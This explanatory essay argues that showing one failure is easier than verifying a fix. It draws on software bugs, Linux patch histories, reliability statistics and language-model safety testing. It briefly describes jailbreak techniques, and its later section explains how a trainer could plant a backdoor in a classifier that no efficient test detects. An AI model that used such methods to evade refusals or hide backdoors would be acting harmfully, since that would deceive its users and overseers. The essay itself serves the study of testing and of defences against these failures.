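# Why demonstrating a failure is easier than verifying a fix

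## What a single failure shows and what a fix claims

Confirming that a flaw in a complex system has been fixed is usually harder than finding the flaw. Someone with one input that crashes a program can show a sceptic the crash in a few seconds. An engineer who says the crash is fixed is making a claim about untested inputs, about features the repair may have affected, and often about future versions of the program. Programmers have known about this imbalance since at least the 1960s. It also matters for machine-learning systems, because developers repair them often and have less evidence for judging whether a repair worked.

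A *witness* is a single case (an input, a game, a transcript) that shows a system failing and that other people can check. A *universal claim* is a claim about every case in some set, such as "no input makes this program crash". A *fix* (also called a *patch* or *repair*) is a change intended to remove a flaw. A *variant* is a different input that triggers the same underlying flaw as a known witness. A *flaw class* is all the inputs or code locations that fail for the same underlying reason. A *regression* is something that worked before a change and fails after it.

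Suppose a web form crashes when a customer called O'Brien registers, because the program treats the apostrophe as the end of the text. O'Brien's registration is a witness, and D'Angelo's would be a variant. The flaw class includes every name with an apostrophe and every other form on the site that handles text the same way. If the programmer's fix is to accept only letters, it introduces a regression, because Anne-Marie, whose hyphen worked before, can no longer register.

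### Programs, language models and classifiers

In conventional software, the flaw is in code that one person wrote and another can read. If it gives an attacker some power over the program, security researchers call it a vulnerability, and it gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The witness is then usually an *exploit* or *proof of concept*, a file, message or command that triggers the flaw.

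A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text its developers don't want it to produce. Developers then fine-tune the model by training the same weights on a smaller set of example conversations with good answers, or on answers that people or automatic checks have scored, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes largely from fine-tuning. No line of code contains the refusal, so developers can't repair it by editing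 one. They usually have to train the model further, which changes a great many weights at once, or put a filter around it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks place the request in a story or claim a professional purpose. Others put it in a code or a rare language, or append a string of odd characters found by automated search. A transcript is enough to show that a jailbreak worked. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of jailbreak failures for testing repairs, defines such a failure as a prompt with clearly harmful intent, paired with a completion from a particular model that answers it with help someone could act on. A harmful prompt alone does not qualify, since the model might have refused it.

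Adversarial examples are related to jailbreaks but older, and are best known from image classifiers. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, calculates how each pixel value affects the classifier's error, and shifts the values slightly in the directions that raise it. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it wrongly. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Even if each value could only stay the same or rise by one step, the photograph would have 2^150,528 near-copies, and a claim that the classifier is robust on this one photograph has to hold for all of them.

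### "Some case fails" and "no case fails"

The claim that a system is free of the flaw is universal, meaning that the system behaves properly on every input it may meet. The denial is existential, meaning that the system misbehaves on at least one of those inputs. One such input proves the denial, however many possible inputs there are. A thousand successful runs prove that the system behaves properly on those thousand inputs, but as a matter of logic they prove nothing about any other.

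How far short that falls depends on the size of S, which is large even for very modest machines. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2^54 possible multiplications to perform, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not say in advance which few they would ask for. Testing a sample could miss whole groups of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded, in a now-famous sentence, that "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." Most people quote it from the 1972 book *Structured Programming*, where it appears on page 6, according to Paulson (1995) in *Question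 on Dijkstra Quote*.

A larger program is also less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

Dijkstra's rule has exceptions, most obviously when there are few enough inputs to test them all. His own remedy was to stop treating the machine as a black box and build programs whose structure lets a person reason about all inputs at once. This can work very well for code, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, whose weights nobody designed to be read. Even a finished proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, and the specification may be incomplete or rest on a false assumption about the world.

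The philosopher Karl Popper described the same asymmetry in science in the 1930s. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Popper held that surviving tests *corroborates* a theory without proving it, and that harder tests corroborate it more. Meyer applies this to programming in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008). Ten million test runs are "a drop in the ocean of possible cases", and the only link between tests and quality that Meyer considers indisputable is that a failed test is evidence of poor quality. Meyer therefore defines testing a program as trying to make it fail.

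The black swan example is slightly too simple, though. The physicist Pierre Duhem and, later, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no hypothesis can be tested alone. A prediction O follows from the hypothesis H together with background assumptions A about the instruments, the samples and the person who recorded the reading. If O fails to appear, we can conclude only that H or something in A is false. For example, the supposed black swan might be a goose, or a white swan covered in soot.

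The result of a software test depends on the test script, the machine it runs on and the *oracle*, Meyer's word for the criterion that decides whether a run passed. Any of them can be wrong. The newsletter essay gives an example of a false alarm: its author repaired a small function, and the proof-checking tool Dafny then reported a possible error on an empty list, although the list could not be empty at that point. A missed failure is worse for anyone judging a repair. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, built a system in which one AI agent patches a program and another attacks the patch, and found that they needed three verdicts for each attack: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. If the program fails to compile or the run times out, the attack does not succeed, and a script with only two verdicts would record a successful repair.

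With language models, people more often dispute the oracle, for example whether an answer was harmful or merely vague. *PatchBench* leaves borderline outputs out of its collection because nobody can tell whether a patch removed an unclear failure.

Duhem and Quine's argument weakens the asymmetry but doesn't remove it. Someone who doubts a reported failure can rerun it on another machine, read the script, and ask a second expert about the output. The doubt concerns one case, so a finite amount of checking usually settles it. The background assumptions behind a universal claim must hold for every case it covers, including cases nobody has run.

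### Four claims in "it is fixed"

An engineer who says "it is fixed" may be claiming any or all of the following:

1. The reported case no longer works.
2. Its variants no longer work either.
3. Everything that worked before still works.
4. The repair will survive later changes to the system.

Existing definitions of a good patch cover overlapping parts of this list. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, requires that a patch fix the vulnerability, introduce no new bugs and keep the program's correct behaviour. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, is stricter about variants in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). It calls a patch complete only if it is both correct, meaning the vulnerability can no longer be exploited at all, and comprehensive, meaning the same fix is in place everywhere the program needs it. The distinction is useful because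 a variant can be either another input to the same piece of code or another piece of code with the same mistake, and a patch can deal with one kind but not the other.

The reported case is the odd one out in the list, because it is not a universal claim. It concerns one input, and a tester can check it by replaying the witness, which is what a *proof-of-concept test* does. The cost is about that of the original demonstration. (A language model needs several replays, since most models choose their words partly at random and a single refusal may be luck.)

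Checking the claim about variants requires either someone who knows the patch to try to get round it, or an expert to work out the root cause and show that the patch removes it for every input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for the number of vulnerabilities waiting, so in practice the field mostly relies on replaying the exploit and rerunning the developers' tests. A patch can pass both checks while the defect stays reachable by another path through the program.

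The usual evidence that a fix broke nothing else is that same set of developers' tests, but passing them shows nothing about behaviour they don't exercise. A program with a narrow job may have tests for most of what its users do with it. A general-purpose language model has no such set of tests, because people use it for nearly everything that can be written down. A fix to how it refuses requests could in principle affect its help with chemistry homework, its translations or its politeness.

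On the day of the repair, a team cannot have evidence about later changes. It can, however, keep the witness as a permanent test and run it again after every change. Meyer makes this a principle, arguing that old faults have a "deplorable propensity" to come back. The practice takes little effort and is worth doing, but the test covers only the case that someone originally reported. It will still pass if a later change reopens the flaw for a variant.

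Blocking the reported case is weak evidence that a patch blocks the others. A patch that only rejects inputs identical to the witness would pass the replay and break almost nothing, but every variant would still work. Few engineers would write that patch on purpose, but the person or program writing a patch normally has the witness in hand and works until it stops succeeding. The finished patch therefore has little chance of failing the replay, so passing it corroborates very little, in Popper's terms. Iranmanesh and colleagues use the term "oracle reuse" for using the same evidence to guide the patch and then to certify it. When they ran their attacking agent against AI-written patches that had already blocked the original exploit, it found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability in 41% of runs.

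At the other extreme, a program that rejects all input has no vulnerable variants left, but nobody can use it. Between these extremes, a patch that blocks more broadly tends to catch more variants but also to block more legitimate uses. Good results on variants can therefore be a warning sign of regressions, and a tester who measures only variants or only regressions can make a bad patch look excellent.

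### A Linux flaw that took two patches

CVE-2012-0038 was a flaw in XFS, one of the file systems that Linux can use to organise a disk. XFS can store an access control list with a file. The list is a table of who may do what with the file, and it includes a count of its entries. When Linux loads the table, it reads the count from the disk and reserves enough memory for a fixed header plus the count times the size of one entry.

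An attacker can prepare a disk with an absurdly large count. The multiplication may then exceed the largest number the machine can hold and wrap round to a small one, so Linux reserves too little memory and data can run past the end of the reserved block. NVD's *CVE-2012-0038*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this as a heap-based buffer overflow that a local user could use to crash the system.

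Christoph Hellwig, an XFS developer, wrote the first patch, *xfs: validate acl count*, on 20 November 2011. It added two lines that stop and report corrupted data if the count exceeds the permitted maximum, which was 25 in the XFS code of the time. The patch looks right, and it correctly rejects a count of 26 or a million.

The trouble was in the line above, which declared the count as a signed integer. The disk format stored the count as an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold any number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A signed 32-bit integer uses the same bit patterns, but the upper half of them stand for negative numbers. The new check therefore treated a count of three billion as a negative number, which is not greater than 25.

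| Count on the disk | Value in the first patch's check | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | accepts | accepts |
| 26 | 26 | rejects | rejects |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | rejects | rejects |
| 3,000,000,000 | −1,294,967,296 | accepts | rejects |
| 4,294,967,295 | −1 | accepts | rejects |

Xi Wang posted the correction, *xfs: fix acl count validation* (2011), on 12 December. It changes a single line, from "int" to "unsigned int", because, as Wang explains, the count "can go negative and bypass the check". Hellwig reviewed it, as did the maintainer Ben Myers, who replied "Looks good. Nice catch!" (Myers 2011, *Re: xfs*) and committed it on 16 December. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, a study of vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) put the delay at 18 days. That is shorter than the gap from the date on Hellwig's patch, presumably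 because they count from its arrival in the repository. They also note that the first patch was public during the delay and could have shown attackers where to look.

Of all the counts above 25, the first patch rejected 2,147,483,622 and let through 2,147,483,648, slightly more than half. A tester drawing counts at random from the full range would very probably have found the hole within a few tries, but one who replayed a single corrupted list with a count of, say, a million would have seen the patch work. The mistake also made it into a release. Wang (2012), *CVE request*, sent to a security mailing list on 10 January, warned that both patches were necessary and that Linux 3.2 contained only the first.

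Whether the second patch closed the flaw class depends on how one describes the class. It did if the flaw is "XFS accepts a count above the maximum", but not if it is "Linux acts on a list length it has not properly checked". In June 2013, Carpenter (2013), in *vfs: check for integer overflows in posix_acl_alloc()*, cited Wang's correction and pointed to similar code in another file system, ext4, which checked for negative counts but had no upper limit, the reverse of Hellwig's patch. Carpenter proposed a check in the shared function that reserves the memory, which would have covered every file system that calls it. The draft divided before it subtracted, which made its limit far too high, and Carpenter acknowledged the mistake and withdrew the draft the same day.

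XFS itself also kept changing. A later patch replaced the fixed maximum of 25 with one that depends on the version of the disk format, and rewrote the lines that used it. In October 2015, *xfs: Validate the length of on-disk ACLs* (Gruenbacher, 2015) added a comparison between the count and the actual length of the stored data. Until then, a count of 20 in front of three entries would have been accepted, because 20 is a permitted number. Both patches kept Wang's "unsigned". If either developer had removed it, a stored test with a count of a million would still have passed.

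The fix for CVE-2018-7191, a crash that Linux suffered when a program gave a virtual network device an invalid name, broke existing behaviour. Cong Wang (2017), in *tun: call dev_get_valid_name() before register_netdevice()*, added a check on the name but treated every non-zero result as an error, although positive results meant success. According to Qi and colleagues, the patch therefore rejected most valid device names. The correction, in Kroah-Hartman (2017), *tun: allow positive return values*, describes a narrower group, names in which Linux itself fills in a number. But about two weeks after the first patch, Eikelenboom (2017), in *Linux 4.14-rc6 bisected regression tun devices not working anymore in openvpn*, had already traced the failure of a standard OpenVPN set-up, used for private network connections, to that patch.

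## How much evidence a claim of absence needs

A clean test run is still some evidence that a program works. Ten million runs without a failure make it very unlikely that the program fails one time in a hundred. Statistics can quantify this evidence, which helps in judging how much testing a fix would need.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of the requests it receives, and a tester tries n requests picked at random from the same traffic. Each request passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. The largest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it solves

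(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper advises using the rule for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%, so a surgeon who has done 30 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above about one in ten.

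After 3,000 random trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Suppose the system answers a billion requests a day and has a flaw that affects one request in a million. It will fail about 1,000 times a day, but 3,000 random trials have a 99.7% chance of missing the flaw.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows, at a billion requests |
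|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Three billion trials is three days of the system's entire traffic. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, that the tester recognises a failure when they see it, and that the system stays the same throughout. A fix changes the system, so strictly speaking, earlier trials no longer count and the total starts again from zero.

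### Where the large gap comes from

Random testing by itself creates only a small gap between finding a failure and ruling one out. A failure with rate p turns up after 1/p trials on average, and bounding the rate at p takes about 3/p clean ones. For a one-in-a-million failure that is one million trials against three million. A tester who wanted to be 95% sure of finding the failure would need three million as well, because the equation is the same. (A system does have to be a good deal better than the bound to pass comfortably. With a true rate of one in ten million, it would still fail a test of three million trials about a quarter of the time.)

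The gap between demonstrating a failure and verifying a fix widens once someone has found a request that triggers the failure, because a sceptic can replay that request without repeating the search. A tester with three million clean trials can only hand over a log, so the sceptic must either trust how the tester chose and judged the requests or run millions more.

People looking for failures also rarely search at random. A programmer reads the code for likely mistakes, and an attacker with access to an image classifier can calculate which pixels to change. With a language model, picking a dangerous request and repeating it can be enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it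 answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose words partly at random and received each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An automatic judge scored the 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, it would still report a harmful answer to about 63% of requests when there were none. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the 74% may still come from the judge's mistakes.

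Guidance can also help bound a rate. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, which often gives harmful ones, and weighted each by how much less likely the real model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the real model gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 clean random samples, the rule of three gives a bound of only one in 167. But importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, and it works well only for kinds of harm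 that the unsafe version produces often.

The gap is widest when there is an adversary. A failure rate is an average over some stream of requests, and an attacker chooses which requests to send. Suppose a flaw is triggered by an odd string of characters that appears in one request in a billion. The average failure rate is very low, but an attacker who finds the string can send it every time and succeed every time. Unreliable attacks are useful too. By the same equation as before, a request that works once in 10,000 tries has a 95% chance of working at least once in 30,000 tries. A claim that a system is secure is therefore about its worst input, and no amount of sampling ordinary traffic can bound how often that input causes a failure.

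### Aircraft software

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this statistical problem long before language models existed. Civil airliners were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

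Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for ten billion hours on average before failing. A single copy on a test bench would therefore take about 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce the first failure. An estimate based on that one failure would still be very poor.

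Extrapolation can predict how many repairs a program needs to meet the aviation target, but finding the last bugs can take impractically long. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers find and repair bugs, then extends the curve to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first repair to about 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted line, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure was between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

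The exception is a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. If it handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of surviving another t hours is

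t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds of another thousand. For a 95% chance of no failure, the period ahead can be only a nineteenth of the time already tested, or about 53 hours after a thousand. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can support a stronger claim, but that claim then rests mostly on the prior belief. In one example, someone willing to test for only 1,000 hours could end up expecting a million hours without failure only if they almost believed it at the start. A developer's good record does not justify that much trust. If all ten previous products from the same process met the target, and one starts with no view about the process, the chance that the next will too is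 (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

Further testing improves reliability slowly. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

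Most reliability growth models also assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini object that in a safety-critical system "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". A patch for a fault that appears once in 5,000 years may introduce one that appears every day. They say the only way to gain high confidence that a repair added no new fault appears to be to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure result.

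Software can still be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from running many switches for years, after they had already decided to rely on them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once for as long as the budget lasts. But users send the most popular models billions of requests a day, far more than any test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave in a much larger deployment.

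The work depends on learning more from each test than whether the model passed. Every request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both fail to get a harmful answer when tried once, even though one would succeed about once in a thousand tries and the other about once in a trillion. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it.

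Researchers had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They took the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities from a test set of 100 to 1,000 and extrapolated to the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as hundred-year floods. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, the method assumes that −log Q(n) is a power law in n, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by a given number. Suppose Q is 10^−8 for n = 100 and 10^−4 for n = 10,000. Multiplying n by 100 halves the exponent, so the forecast for n = 1,000,000 is 10^−2. The model would have looked safe in a test of 100 requests, even though the worst request in a million would succeed one time in a hundred.

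Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a lot. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones for anyone deciding whether to release a model. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

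In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that only a useful answer would contain. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

This improves on reporting that nothing went wrong in 900 tests, because it gives developers some idea of when something will go wrong. But the largest deployment in the experiments was at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and the test requests came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their requests in response to the model. Angell and colleagues found that even small changes in wording, not intended as an attack, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

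### Test coverage

Engineers also argue that flaws are absent by showing that their tests reached everything they should have. The oldest measure is *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that ran at least once during testing. It is good at revealing untested code, but a line that works for one value can fail for another. In Hellwig's first patch for the XFS flaw, testing a count of 3 and a count of a million exercises both outcomes of the new check, so coverage of the patch is complete even though negative counts still get through.

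Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs through the same few routines for multiplying and adding. A single prompt can therefore cover most of the code.

Engineers who check chip designs and self-driving cars often measure coverage of situations. They list the factors that matter, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, then generate varied test cases and record which values and combinations have come up. This lets them test dangerous situations that are rare in traffic, which random sampling can miss. But ten factors with ten values each give ten billion combinations, too many to test. Testers commonly cover only the 4,500 pairs of values from different factors, and accept that they may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

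The more serious limitation is that somebody has to write the list, so complete coverage means only that the tests reached everything that person thought of. A delivery robot once stopped at the edge of a road and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off the crossing. A list of dangerous robot movements would not have included this, because the robot was not moving.

### Certificates for failure and for absence

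For some systems, an algorithm can in principle cover every possible input without running each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents such a method for neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The paper applies it to 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One question was whether a network could ever advise that the way was clear while another aircraft was close by and on a collision course.

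If we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which give zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly decide whether any input in the permitted range breaks the rule. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible settings, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex proved several of the properties without examining most of these settings. Its inventors also showed that the general problem is *NP-complete*, so nobody should expect a method that is fast on every network.

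NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Can this network break the rule?" is such a question. The certificate, or witness, is an input that makes the network break the rule, and checking it means running the network once. An NP-complete question is in NP and is at least as hard as every other question in NP.

The proof of hardness turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies them all. The network has one input for each letter, 1 for true and 0 for false, and for each condition a ReLU that helps compute

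1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The value for each condition is 1 if at least one part of the condition is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up these values, so with 50 conditions, its output can reach 50 only if some choice satisfies all of them. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach 50 would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

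The original proof relied on the unproven assumption that a violating input would be short enough to write down, which is not obvious when inputs are real numbers that may have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, proved that whenever a violating input exists, there is one whose length grows at most polynomially with the size of the network and the rule. They also fixed a flaw in how the proof encoded true and false, and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

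The opposite question, "Does this network always obey the rule?", belongs to *coNP*, the class of questions where a "no" has a short certificate, in this case an input that violates the rule. There is no known certificate for "yes" that is short for every network, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists, which is the conjecture that NP and coNP differ. A particular network may still have a short proof that it obeys the rule, and Reluplex found the answer for some of the aircraft networks in reasonable time.

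However, complexity theory does not imply that failures are easy to find. Whether a violation exists and whether none exists are the same question, so a method that always finds a violation when there is one also proves absence when it finishes without finding any. The difference is that a violation, once found, can be shown to someone else, who can check it without repeating the search.

### Rice's theorem

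The problem is worse for programs in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Crash detection illustrates why. If you add a crashing instruction to the end of a program that can't otherwise crash, the new program crashes exactly when the original would have finished. A perfect crash detector could therefore be used to determine which programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

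To look for a crash, a computer can run a program on its first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three, and so on. If some input crashes the program, this search will eventually find it. If none does, the search never ends, and no other procedure can confirm the absence of crashes for every crash-free program.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is always right about every program. Some software can still be verified, because a tool may answer "don't know" and programmers can write programs in a style that makes proofs easier. The theorem also applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A language model that reads and writes a limited number of words has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could test them all. In practice there are too many to test, as there were for Dijkstra's multiplier,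 and the number is vastly larger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The flaws discussed so far were accidental. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined what happens if the person who trains a model wants to hide a flaw in it. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

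One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, which then treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the hidden mechanism takes over the decision. A random application has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature, so even billions of clean trials would give practically no evidence that the mechanism is absent. Finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes this. The guarantee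 applies to a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers. Someone who read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, though they still couldn't trigger the hidden mechanism.

The other constructions stay hidden even from someone who inspects every weight, but they cover only two simple types of network. Both have one hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, which it draws from a distribution with a secret pattern. For one type, detecting the pattern would mean solving problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For the other, which uses ReLUs, it would mean solving the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a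 random graph. If these problems are as hard as researchers think, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

This makes claims of robustness hard to verify. Suppose some training method of this kind produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If the method admits an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that has an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an honestly trained one. An inspector who sees only the finished classifier can't certify the robust one without also certifying the backdoored one.

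The result depends on a dishonest trainer, and the constructions that survive full inspection do not cover large language models, whose developers adjust all the weights over a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training, and they also describe ways to disable some backdoors without detecting them. In the random-weight networks, a single example would reveal the key, because the company triggers the backdoor by adding the same key to every input. Anyone who obtains one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any application.

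## Security patches that stop one case and miss the class

Software security has better records of failed fixes than most fields. Open-source projects keep a record of every change, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities links many flaws to their patches. Researchers still report very different failure rates, mostly because they counted different things.

*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) cites two older estimates. Yin and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after the release of large operating systems and judged about 15 to 24% of the fixes incorrect. Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% left part of the vulnerability in place and about 5% caused regressions. Security fixes in their data were smaller than other bug fixes, with a median of seven changed lines, which may partly explain the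 lower rates.

Of the 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches that Qi and colleagues examined, 1,646 had more than one patch. In 830 of these records, developers had applied a fix separately to several versions or projects, which doesn't mean that an earlier patch failed. But 641 records contained an incomplete fix and 119 contained a fix that introduced a new bug (one record can fall into several categories). These are 2.6% and 0.5% of the 25,113 CVEs, well below Li and Paxson's estimates. One likely reason is that the count includes a later patch only if someone linked it to the same record, and a way around an old patch often gets its own CVE number.

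Developers miss cases partly because a bug report often describes a single route to the flaw. They patch that location and find the others later. To fix CVE-2012-6537, which leaked information from Linux's memory, developers needed three patches to three functions in the same file. Each patch added the same instruction to clear a block of memory before use.

Attackers also look for the places a patch missed. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before the developers have released a patch. By Google's count, 6 of the 24 zero-days caught in use in 2020 were variants of previously patched flaws, as were 17 of the 41 in 2022. These figures suggest that recently patched code is a good place to look for the next exploit, but they are not failure rates for patches, because they leave out the patches that nobody bypassed.

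### Follow-up fixes in the Linux kernel

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has unusually good records. A developer who repairs a faulty change normally names it in a line that begins "Fixes:". Beale used these lines to count *follow-ups*, fixes that name an earlier fix as the faulty change. Beale directed the work, but Claude models collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text, and other AI models reviewed the drafts. The kernel's history is public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

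Across 101,161 fixes from 2014 to 2024, larger fixes needed more follow-ups:

| Lines changed by the fix | Number of fixes | Follow-ups per 100 fixes within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 28,535 | 2.3 |
| 3–5 | 21,745 | 3.6 |
| 6–10 | 18,225 | 5.7 |
| 11–20 | 14,963 | 9.4 |
| 21–40 | 9,962 | 13.8 |
| 41–80 | 5,177 | 22.6 |
| 81–160 | 1,939 | 35.1 |
| 161–320 | 493 | 57.4 |
| 321–1,000 | 122 | 63.1 |

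If s is the number of lines changed, the expected number of follow-ups within two years is roughly

N(s) = 0.004 + 0.013 × s^0.70

The formula gives 0.07 follow-ups for a ten-line fix and 0.33 for a hundred-line fix, so a fix ten times as long needs about five times as many. The formula is less accurate for very large fixes. It predicts 0.95 follow-ups at 453 lines, the average for the last row of the table, but the true figure was 0.63.

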